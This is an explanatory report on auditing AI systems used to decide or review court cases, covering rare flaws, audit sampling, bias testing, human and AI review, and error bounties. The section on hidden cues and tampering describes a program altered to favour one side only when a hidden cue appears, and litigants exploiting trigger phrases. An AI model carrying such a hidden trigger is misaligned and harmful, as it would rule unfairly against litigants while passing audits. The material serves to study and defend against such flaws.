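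Legal experts disagree much more. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a small test in which three people graded language models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was came to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Three language models that graded the same work agreed with each other more, at 0.41, but their grades matched the average human grade only weakly. The quality of a model's reasoning was also almost unrelated to whether it had predicted the court's decision correctly.

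Ordinary disagreement between reviewers can hide a rare flaw. If two careful reviewers differ on 5% of cases, they will disagree on 15 files in a sample of 300, and one odd result caused by the flaw will not attract much attention among those 15.

For some decisions, nobody can observe whether the judge was right. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, an auditor can count that as a mistake. But if the judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can know whether he would have committed a crime if released. An audit of later crimes can therefore find decisions that were too lenient, but not ones that were too harsh.

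Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tried to get round this problem in a 2018 study of bail in New York City, partly by using the fact that some judges release more people than others. Hasday quotes their estimate that an algorithm could cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Hasday argues that such comparisons are difficult in any area of law, including bail. A judge may also have legitimate aims that a crime figure leaves out, such as letting a defendant keep his job.

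*Accuracy and the Robot Judge* proposes instead to measure accuracy by how often a judge's decisions match those that appeal judges reach in the same cases. Software that matched them more often than human trial judges do would count as more accurate. This gives the auditor an answer to check against, but only for cases that somebody appealed, and debtors who lose €12 do not appeal.

Hasday also considers software that copies what most qualified judges would decide. He relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, which assumes that the judges decide independently. If each of 11 judges has a 70% chance of being right, the majority has a 92% chance. But if each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong. If each has a 40% chance of being right, as might happen in a case with a misleading feature, the majority has only a 25% chance. Software that copied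 the majority would therefore be least reliable in the cases where a rare flaw is most likely.

### Volokh's test for AI judges

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, avoids having to define a correct decision by asking which opinions persuade experts. In his proposed Modified John Henry Test, a program would compete with perhaps ten average human performers on ten tasks. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, would compare the results without knowing which came from the program. To pass, the program would need to do at least as well as the average human competitor.

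Volokh chose persuasion as the measure because experts disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, but each can say whether an opinion convinced her. He would test fact-finding with recordings of witnesses in cases where the organisers know who is lying.

Volokh compares passing the test to being promoted in a law firm. Partners check an associate's drafts one by one, which he calls retail evaluation. When they make her a partner, they replace those checks with one wholesale judgment about the quality of her work. In the same way, a program could start deciding cases itself if judges almost never had to change its drafts. Volokh thinks that American courts would need a constitutional amendment first and that private arbitration would be a good place to experiment.

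A wholesale test is a poor way to find rare flaws. A program that did well in all ten tasks could still fail in about a quarter of all cases, by the same 95% standard as before. The organisers could set thousands of tasks, but a panel could not read that many opinions closely. Human competitors have rare flaws too, so a program could deserve to pass even if it was wrong whenever a debtor paid on 29 February, for example. The danger is that a court would stop checking individual decisions once the program had passed.

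An audit's findings also depend heavily on who sits on the panel. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), respondents rated judgments drafted by chatbots above human ones on several measures. Even Llama 2, an old model, did better than the human drafters on comprehensiveness and accuracy. The judges who marked AI answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber were far harsher. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), they found "cardinal errors", and one warned that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model's marks for the same answers differed substantially from the judges' marks, so a court probably can't save money by replacing Volokh's panel with software.

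Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to judging AI by its output at all. He imagines a "syntax monster" that uses patterns in earlier texts to predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. If the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, its real basis for the order is that certain words tend to follow others, which gives Tom no reason to pay. He concludes that AI cannot give a valid legal decision, even if it never makes a mistake.

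Volokh answers that people should care about results, and that a system follows rules if expert readers find its opinions consistent with them. His view is more convincing for a calculation of interest, where Tom can check the sum, than for a criminal sentence that depends on how much weight a judge gave to remorse. No audit can settle this disagreement, because Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection would apply even to a system that made no errors.

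### Paired tests and invented cases

Volokh also proposes a test for prejudice. An auditor periodically gives the program two cases that differ only in a witness's demographic attributes, such as race or sex. The program must have no memory of the first case when it decides the second. If the results differ, the auditor asks for an explanation, and if the explanation does not persuade the evaluators, programmers change the system. Nobody can reliably test a human judge this way, because she would recognise the case the second time.

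*LLMs on Trial* (2025) uses the same approach on a much larger set of attributes. It inserts a sentence into a case to state, for example, whether the defendant has a private lawyer, a public lawyer or no lawyer. Other sentences give the presiding judge's religion, sexual orientation or savings. A long list like this can catch some flaws that nobody suspected, because it includes attributes few lawyers would think to test, such as whether the judge has a million yuan in the bank.

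The main advantage of testing the software is that the auditor can invent as many cases as she likes, while an audit of past decisions can cover only the three debtors who happened to pay on 29 February. A four-year cycle has 1,461 dates, so she could try a part payment on every one and would be certain to find a flaw that depends on the date alone.

Combinations are much harder to cover. If a case has 30 features that are each present or absent, there are more than a billion possible combinations. Testing every pair of features takes at most 1,740 cases and would reveal any flaw that depends on just two features, but it could miss a flaw that appears only when a debtor paid on 29 February, moved house and owed money to two creditors.

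An auditor needs to run each test of a language model more than once. If a flaw appears in one run out of 20, the auditor needs about 60 runs of the same case to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Experiments on AI judges

Researchers have a weak standard of comparison for AI judges because they know little about how consistent human judges are. *The Judge Variable* (2025) explains that a controlled experiment has proved impractical, since judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent.

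*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared similar past cases in which judges had decided whether to grant a personal bond, which lets a defendant go free before trial without paying money up front. Most judges made the same decision in 60% to 80% of their own similar cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Decisions also depended heavily on which judge a defendant faced. Similar cases are not identical, so judges may have had good reasons for some of the differences.

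*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges, this time with the language model GPT-4o. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. The human judges had been influenced to some extent by the defendant's character.

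University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no such mistakes. Posner doubts that this makes the models better judges. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want students as judges. Rigidity is useful when the rule is right for the case, but it is a risk for a litigant whose unusual circumstances call for an exception.

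*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports much less consistency. The researchers wrote 500 questions based on real cases in which the judges had disagreed with each other. Each question asked which of two parties should win. When leading models were given the same text repeatedly, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, they sometimes chose one party and sometimes the other.

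The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how models interpret legal language and found that changing the format of the question could lead to "wildly different conclusions". The models' answers had only a weak to moderate correlation with human judgments.

The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the contrast. Posner's experiments involved a fairly clear rule, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases that had divided real judges. Unstable answers are also a problem for auditors. If software wrongly rules against a tenant on Monday, an auditor who reruns the same file on Friday may get the correct result and conclude that nothing went wrong. Courts should therefore keep the original output and the exact software version and settings that produced it.

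The evidence on accuracy is mixed. On the Polish exam, the models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and a group of people to make 25 judgments of reasonableness, a standard used throughout the law. The models generally agreed with the people, though the models' answers varied less and they sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favour governments and corporations.

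Many of the models in these experiments now have stronger successors, which may make fewer mistakes. But none of the experiments was designed to find a flaw that affects 1 case in 10,000. A model could do well in all of them and still fail on the unusual facts of a real dispute.

### Hidden cues, exploitation and tampering

A test case can reveal a flaw only if it contains whatever triggers the flaw. Volokh warns that an AI judge might learn to rely on irrelevant details, such as particular words that happened to appear in successful briefs. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences. A court that tested a million a day would need more than 2,700 years to try them all.

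A flaw like this stays rare only while nobody knows about it. A debt collection company that discovered a phrase that triggers the flaw in its favor could put it in every claim, and a flaw that once affected three people a year might affect thousands. Random audits would then find it more easily, but many people would already have lost their cases.

Volokh notes that publishing the software would let an advocacy group run its own tests for bias without having to persuade the government to do so. But a wealthy litigant could also test thousands of versions of its argument and submit the one that works best. Unless somebody pays outsiders to report weaknesses, they may profit more from exploiting them. A court could reduce the risk by limiting how many tests each outsider may run and keeping a record of them.

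In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), one language model writes arguments for each side, and another reads them with the facts and decides the case. An auditor could study part of this problem by using such a setup to test whether better advocacy changes the result when the facts stay the same. Some effect would be normal, since good advocacy also sways human judges.

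Tampering is harder to detect than an accidental flaw because somebody is trying to hide it. Volokh imagines a program that outsiders or dishonest designers have altered to favour one side only when a case contains a certain cue. The program would pass any test that lacked the cue. Inspecting the code may not help if the program relies on machine learning. More practical protections include restricting who can change the software, recording each change and confirming that the version in use is the one the auditors approved.

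### When the software changes

An audit applies only to the version of the software that the auditors tested. If a supplier updates its language model, a flaw can disappear or a new one can appear even if the court doesn't change its procedures. Learned Hand's software for judges combines models from three companies, so an update by any of them might affect its drafts.

Replacing one model with another can greatly change the answers. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which researchers asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract to accept a better offer, if compensation would leave the other party no worse off. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. The systems were giving advice, not deciding a case, but a court that changed suppliers might see a similar shift in its rulings.

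Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes rules for this problem in American government agencies. An agency would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when an update alters the rule the system applies, and the agency would then have to follow a new legal procedure. Courts could adopt the same idea.

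After an update, a court can also run the old and new versions on the same 30,000 files and have staff read only the cases in which the results differ. This would reveal a flaw that the update introduced, however rare, as long as a case in the files triggered it. It would not reveal a flaw present in both versions.

Caputo also wants reviewing courts to show "deference to audit", which means they would check that an agency has tested its AI against set standards rather than defer to the agency's expertise. That would encourage agencies to audit their AI. But someone harmed by a rare flaw could be worse off if a court treated a clean audit as evidence against her, because an audit of 300 files is almost as likely to come back clean if the flaw exists as if it doesn't.

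### One system or many judges?

A single system can repeat one mistake across a whole jurisdiction. Suppose a state with 3 million cases a year uses one program for all of them, and a flaw affects 1 case in 10,000. The flaw would harm 300 people a year. Volokh worries about this kind of monoculture because one program might decide far more cases than any human judge. Someone who tampered with the program could also affect all 3 million cases, rather than only the cases of one bribed judge.

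The same concentration makes the flaw easier to find. Auditors of the statewide program would need to read about 30,000 files for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 300 cases. Now suppose 100 counties use 100 different programs, each with its own flaw and 30,000 cases. The flaws still harm 300 people in total, but for the same chance of finding each flaw, the auditors would need to read 18,950 files from every county, or nearly 1.9 million. Once they find the flaw in the statewide program, one repair protects everybody. Caputo makes the related point that agencies can often reuse one evaluation of a system for many decisions.

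Human judges are even harder to audit than 100 programs because they can't decide the same case twice without the first decision influencing the second, and they change over time. Correcting a judge who habitually misreads one type of contract doesn't correct a colleague who has the same habit. Volokh adds that judges can share errors too, since many have similar backgrounds and training.

Disagreement among judges exposes mistakes. If one judge allows a type of claim and another rejects it, lawyers will notice and ask a higher court to decide who is right. A single program treats every such claim the same way, so lawyers have no inconsistency to notice. A court could recreate some of that disagreement by running a second system in the background and reading the cases where the two differ.

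Two language models may be too similar to check each other well. The 26 models that Patel and colleagues tested gave more uniform answers than people did and tended to favour the same kinds of party. The models that graded reasoning about European human rights cases also agreed with one another more than with the human graders. When two models agree, they may be making the same mistake. A program that follows coded rules, or a person who decides the case before seeing the software's answer, would be a more independent check.

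A central system is probably safer for simple calculations if the court audits it properly and can fix it quickly. For decisions that call for discretion, experts may disagree about what needs fixing, and the case for keeping many different judges is stronger.

Crootof raises another objection to central systems, which she calls "technological–legal lock-in". When programmers translate a legal rule into code, the rule becomes harder to change. Human judges live among the people they judge and absorb new social norms, so their decisions gradually change. Software keeps applying the choices its programmer made earlier, perhaps in another place. Crootof fears that courts will stagnate and lose legitimacy as a result.

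For example, a program might treat a letter to a debtor's last known address as reasonable notice, and could continue to do so long after most people had stopped opening their post. A few human judges might begin to require an email or a text message, and a higher court could then consider whether they were right. If the program decided these cases instead, the question would reach the higher court only if a debtor appealed, and debtors who never opened the letter would rarely do so.

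An audit can make lock-in worse. If auditors score software by how well it matches past rulings, they will give the program that ignores emails an excellent score. Hasday's comparison with appeal decisions has the same weakness when the appeals are old.

Crootof's worry is less serious for rules that a legislature changes directly. If a new law lowers the interest rate, programmers can update one system faster than a court can retrain hundreds of judges. But institutions do not always make technically easy changes, as the long delay in repairing Washington's prison software showed. Courts could approve any decision-making software only for a limited time. When the approval expired, the software would have to pass new tests, written by people who know the current law, before the court could use it again.

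## Do human and AI reviewers catch the mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of the mistakes that software makes but miss others because they lack time or trust the output too much. This matters because most official guidance on AI in courts relies on a person to check the output. AI reviewers can find many obvious errors in a judgment, but they also raise false alarms, and two similar models are likely to miss the same errors.

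### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even when it is irrelevant. Thomson Reuters cites an experiment with 167 US federal magistrate judges, which Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich published in 2001. The judges read about a man whom a truck had seriously injured and decided how much money he should receive. Some also read that the defendant had asked the court to dismiss the case, claiming it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request had no merit, since the injuries were plainly worth far more. The judges who read it awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from the others.

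*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, lists further studies of anchoring. In one, German legal professionals rolled dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either three or nine. People who rolled a nine proposed an average of about eight months in prison, compared with about five months for those who rolled a three.

A risk score or a draft award is more believable than a number rolled on dice, so it may influence a judge's decision at least as strongly. But following a number is a mistake only if the number is wrong or irrelevant, since an accurate score is evidence.

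Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A judge reviewing an AI-written draft faces a similar temptation, because rewriting the draft can take much longer than signing it.

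The evidence of automation bias is weaker for experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The law students who tested an AI assistant on Los Angeles debt cases accepted some of its mistakes but were more accurate with it overall.

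### How judges use risk scores

Judges do not automatically follow risk scores or reliably correct them. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia, where a tool recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Judges who used it imposed markedly less jail time but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

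An earlier study of Virginia by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac also found that sentences varied with the scores, but it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges often departed from the scores to be lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk but many judges consider less to blame. A reviewer who counted every departure as an error would mistake a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing for a failure to understand statistics.

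Human review can add a bias that the software did not have. Kentucky has required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions since 2011, with release without cash bail as the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Alex Albright found that judges overrode this default more often for Black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white defendants. In an experiment with 340 American judges, Jennifer Skeem and colleagues found that the same risk information made judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to imprison a poor one.

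### Does human oversight legitimise flawed software?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, makes the best-known case against relying on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools. When a tool makes a mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

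Some of the difficulty is practical. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

*State v. Loomis* fits his argument. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score calculated by a secret method, partly because they could weigh it against other information, but it did not ask for evidence that judges do this well.

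Recent experiments support the claim that human review reassures people whether or not it works. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. This gap disappeared when a human had the final say over an algorithm's recommendation, even if that person barely examined it. It closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal check makes a bad system look fair.

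Green wants an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight the agency proposes. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the tool.

One reply to Green is that trained professionals may do better than the people in many of the experiments he relied on. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

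Districts where a typical share of judges were in the specific-training group resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and the appeal rate fell slightly. Training also steered judges towards tasks such as improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that the judges caught the assistant's mistakes. A steady appeal rate is weak evidence of quality because most people who suffer an error never appeal. The researchers say that data on reversals will take years to arrive. They also used a language model to compare opinions from before and after the experiment, and it rated the trained group's later opinions more highly than the control group's. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of such comparisons, but a model may still give higher ratings to text that another model helped to write.

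Another reply is that even poor human review is better than none. Staff involvement seems to have reduced errors in Michigan's benefit fraud cases, for example, but not enough to justify the system. Green's argument is persuasive against untested review, but much less so when the results have been measured.

The EU's AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) questions whether awareness is enough, since software design and working conditions also cause the problem. For example, a clerk who knows about automation bias will still miss mistakes if they have only four minutes to review each file.

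### The veterans' board that checked its own work

The best test of human quality review comes from a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits, mostly for disability. People wrote the board's decisions, so the study is about review in general, not software. About 90 judges decided some 50,000 cases a year during most of the period studied.

In 1998 the board began to select draft decisions at random for an extra check. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) puts the share at 5% to 10%. A team of experienced staff attorneys read each selected draft before the board issued it. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could then correct the draft.

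Because cases were selected for review at random, they should have been no easier or harder than the rest, so any difference in what happened to them later was probably due to the review. If the review had removed errors, fewer veterans would have appealed those decisions to the next court, and the court would have overturned or sent back fewer of them. With data on nearly 600,000 cases, the researchers found no appreciable effect on either.

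For more than a decade, the board told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) reported that when the team found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent the decision back nearly three-quarters of the time.

The two figures conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the team passes 1,000 decisions, veterans appeal 80, and the court returns 60. Three-quarters of the appeals succeed, but the court finds fault with only 6% of the decisions, and nobody knows how many of the 920 unappealed decisions are wrong. The comparison between randomly selected cases and the rest is better evidence against the programme, because it does not depend on which veterans chose to appeal.

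The researchers attribute the failure to the programme's two conflicting goals. The same team was supposed to correct errors and to produce the accuracy rate, which affected the board's funding. Every error the team recorded made the board look worse, and it counted errors very deferentially. David Ames, who co-wrote the study and had been in charge of the review office, said that it had wasted talented attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number".

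The number also depended on what the board counted as an error. GAO (2002), the audit office of the US Congress, found that the board's early measure was too harsh because it included mistakes in a decision's format that would never lead a court to send it back. Without them, the accuracy rate for 2001 would have been 92%. A later measure, by contrast, made bad decisions look good.

A later GAO report, *VA Disability Benefits*, found shortfalls in how the board calculated its published rate. It also recommended that the board track what judges did with the reviewers' comments, including whether they corrected the errors. According to GAO, the board added procedures for this in December 2024. Without such records, the board can still issue a decision unchanged after a reviewer finds an error in it.

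*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) treats the choice of reviewers, the selection of cases and the standard for an error as separate design choices. The veterans' board selected its cases well but let an interested party define what counted as an error. A court that audits its own software has the same conflict of interest, especially if it has told the public that the software works. It could let an outside body define errors, and could publish the results for reviewed and unreviewed cases side by side.

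### Can AI review judgments?

AI could in principle read every judgment, which no team of attorneys could do. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models find errors in Chinese criminal judgments. Its dataset contains 8,700 judgments, each with a single defendant. The researchers altered some to introduce six kinds of error, such as convicting someone of the wrong offence, leaving out a charge, or imposing a sentence or fine outside the legal limits.

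Each of the 14 models had to determine whether a judgment contained an error, classify the error as one of charge, prison term or fine, and write a correction. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | Detecting an error | Classifying it | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92% | 94% | 73% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 95% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 88% | 92% | 73% |
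| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 89% | 51% |
| LawLLM-7B | 26% | 40% | 31% |

A model built for legal work performed worst. The models generally struggled with fines that depend on the amount of money involved in the crime, and with charges that the judgment had left out. The classification scores are probably too high, because many models reported too few errors and the researchers excluded some of those answers.

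The researchers also compared Qwen3-Max with people on 150 judgments. On detection, the people scored 49.5 out of 100 and the model 48.5. This score averages performance on flawed and sound judgments. If the sample contained only flawed judgments, which seems likely because it was also used to test classification and correction, the highest possible score was 50, and the people caught about 98% of the errors and the model about 94%. The people had a larger lead on correction, scoring 70 to the model's 54. A sample without sound judgments cannot show how often either would object to one.

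False alarms matter because most judgments are sound. Suppose a program catches 90% of flawed judgments and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, which is close to Qwen3-Max's average performance in the main test. In a court with 30,000 cases, 4% of them flawed, it would flag 1,080 flawed cases and 2,880 sound ones, so only 27% of its warnings would be right.

The program could still be useful. Spending 14 minutes on each of the 3,960 flagged cases would take staff about 920 hours, less than half the time Los Angeles now spends on a quick look at every debt case. But nobody would check 120 of the flawed cases. If a rare flaw came from a blind spot that the program shared, those 120 would include every case with that flaw.

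Real errors are probably also harder to find than those in *AR-BENCH*. The models received a statement of the facts and could assume it was true, whereas a real judgment may be wrong because the judge believed a lying witness. The 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

Earlier findings can also influence AI reviewers. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI reviewer's verdict even when the reviewer could inspect the evidence. If a court tells its second program that the first found no errors, the second may agree even if there were some.

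### When one model checks another

Courts may soon use AI both to draft rulings and to screen appeals against them. Learned Hand already sells its software to trial courts and to a state supreme court. If a state used the same product for both tasks, the legal error that produced a wrong ruling could also produce a recommendation not to hear the appeal.

A model may catch somewhat more mistakes in its own draft if it reads the draft as if someone else had written it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct in outside text, a blind spot that averaged 64.5%. A court could avoid some of the problem by having the model review the draft in a new session, but that would not help if the model had the law wrong.

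Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

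Suppose a court has made 1,000 wrong rulings, and a first check misses 20% of them, or 200. If a second check also misses 20%, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, both checks miss only 40 of the wrong rulings, or 4%. If the second check misses the same 200 rulings as the first, it catches no additional mistakes.

Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. If each check misses a share q of errors, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is q² + rq(1 − q). The table applies this formula to several kinds of second check.

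| Second check | Wrong rulings it adds to those already caught | Wrong rulings both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20%, independent of the first | 160 | 40 |
| Misses 20%, correlation 0.2 | 128 | 72 |
| Misses 20%, correlation 0.77 | 37 | 163 |
| Misses 20%, always the same ones | 0 | 200 |
| Misses 50%, independent of the first | 100 | 100 |

The last row is the most useful for a court. A reviewer who misses half of all errors, but not the same ones as the first check, catches far more errors than an excellent program that resembles the first check. The table is only an illustration, because the 0.77 correlation comes from forecasts and nobody has measured it for court rulings.

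Similar models can also make a system look more reliable than it is. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those from 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average, which the researchers used as a rough standard of accuracy. Consistency matters because an offender's punishment should not depend on which judge is available, but agreement between similar models is weak evidence that a sentence was right.

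### What makes review work better

Reviewers need enough time for the number of cases they have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses this as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time a proper review of each item takes, and C is the time reviewers have available. The Los Angeles court does not meet this condition, because its attorneys have less than a third of the time they would need to check debt cases at the law students' pace. Naito cites evidence from American patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

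Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the number of cases keeps growing. Naito calculates that if a court doubles its capacity and its workload grows by 30% a year, the workload will also have doubled after 2.6 years. The 30% rate is only an example, but Worledge and colleagues expect that debt buyers may use AI to file more lawsuits.

Production targets can cancel the benefit of extra staff. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* describes a union-commissioned survey in which about 97% of attorneys at the veterans' board said new quotas had made errors more likely. The union has an interest in lower quotas, but the complaint is consistent with the patent evidence.

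Reviewers also need something to check the output against. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which a model's free-form explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, while links to relevant evidence could make them less likely to do so. For example, a fluent paragraph on why a debt is valid may only reassure a clerk, but a link to the page with the date of the last payment lets her see that the claim was filed too late.

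Time and evidence do little good if reviewers cannot act on what they find. A reviewer should be able to stop an order from taking effect, and should not have to write a longer justification for rejecting a draft than for accepting it. The court should also record how often reviewers disagree with the software and what happens next. If a judge accepts 1,000 drafts in a row, the software may be excellent, or the judge may have stopped reading the drafts.

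Planted errors can show how many mistakes a reviewer misses. Airports test security staff this way, adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A court could similarly mix 50 files with known defects into a reviewer's work and remove them before any order went out. If she caught 30, her detection rate would be about 60%. If she also found 12 real errors in the same period, the true number was probably nearer 20, so she missed about eight.

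Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, since people who almost never see a mistake tend to stop looking for one. Reviewers should know that the court plants errors, but not when. The same files can test an AI reviewer and show whether it misses the same errors as a human reviewer. But the detection rate applies only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A reviewer who catches every missing document and late claim may still approve the wrong amount of interest for a debtor who paid on 29 February.

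## Would paying people to find errors help?

No court appears to run an error bounty, which is a payment to anyone who shows that a decision or a system is wrong. But companies have long paid outsiders to find faults in software, and governments reward people who expose fraud. Their experience suggests that a bounty could help find flaws in court software if outsiders had a copy to test. A bounty would probably help less with rulings that depend on a judge's discretion, because people would disagree about which ones were wrong.

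A bounty could uncover errors that appeals miss. A debtor who lost €12 to a faulty interest formula would have a reason to report it, and so would a law student with no case of her own. Judicial immunity weakens a court's financial reason to prevent errors, and a court that paid for each proven flaw would have a stronger one.

The closest precedent in law may be BountyQuest, a website launched in October 2000. Companies that wanted to challenge a patent used it to offer $10,000 to $50,000 for evidence that the invention was not new. As MIT Technology Review (2001) noted, a winning entry did not automatically invalidate the patent, so the company still had to go to court.

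### Software bug bounties

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a security flaw in software. The makers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, ran one from April 2019 to 31 January 2026. They paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or roughly $1,150 each, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

Higher rewards can bring in better reports. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that the number of bugs with exceptionally good reports rose afterwards from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few of them were unusually productive.

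The improvement was expensive. The number of bugs that Google rated high or critical rose from about 9.9 to 15.3 a month, and the average payment for one rose from $2,292 to $7,558. Google's monthly bill for these bugs grew by about $93,000, or about $17,000 for each additional bug. The researchers, who were all affiliated with Google, caution that other events may have contributed to the increase.

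People using cheap AI tools have since flooded many programmes with false reports, which is why curl stopped paying for reports. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reported that Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products on 1 October 2026 because most automated submissions were invalid. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* adds that Intel has suspended its programme, but does not confirm that AI was the reason.

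People kept sending reports to curl after it stopped paying for them. The project returned to its old reporting platform on 1 March 2026, still without rewards, according to *curl security moves again* (2026). In April its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* that reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. Their quality was high, though only one of that week's seven reports was a confirmed vulnerability. Later that month, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) described the change as "Higher volume, higher quality".

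Better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement, and finding a flaw in widely used software is good for a researcher's reputation. Finding a mistake in a county court's interest calculation would bring much less prestige, so courts might still have to pay.

### Bias bounties

A bias bounty rewards people for showing that an AI system treats some groups unfairly. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found only five programmes up to 2024, all run by American organisations as short contests. Total prizes per contest, where published, ranged from $7,000 to $24,000.

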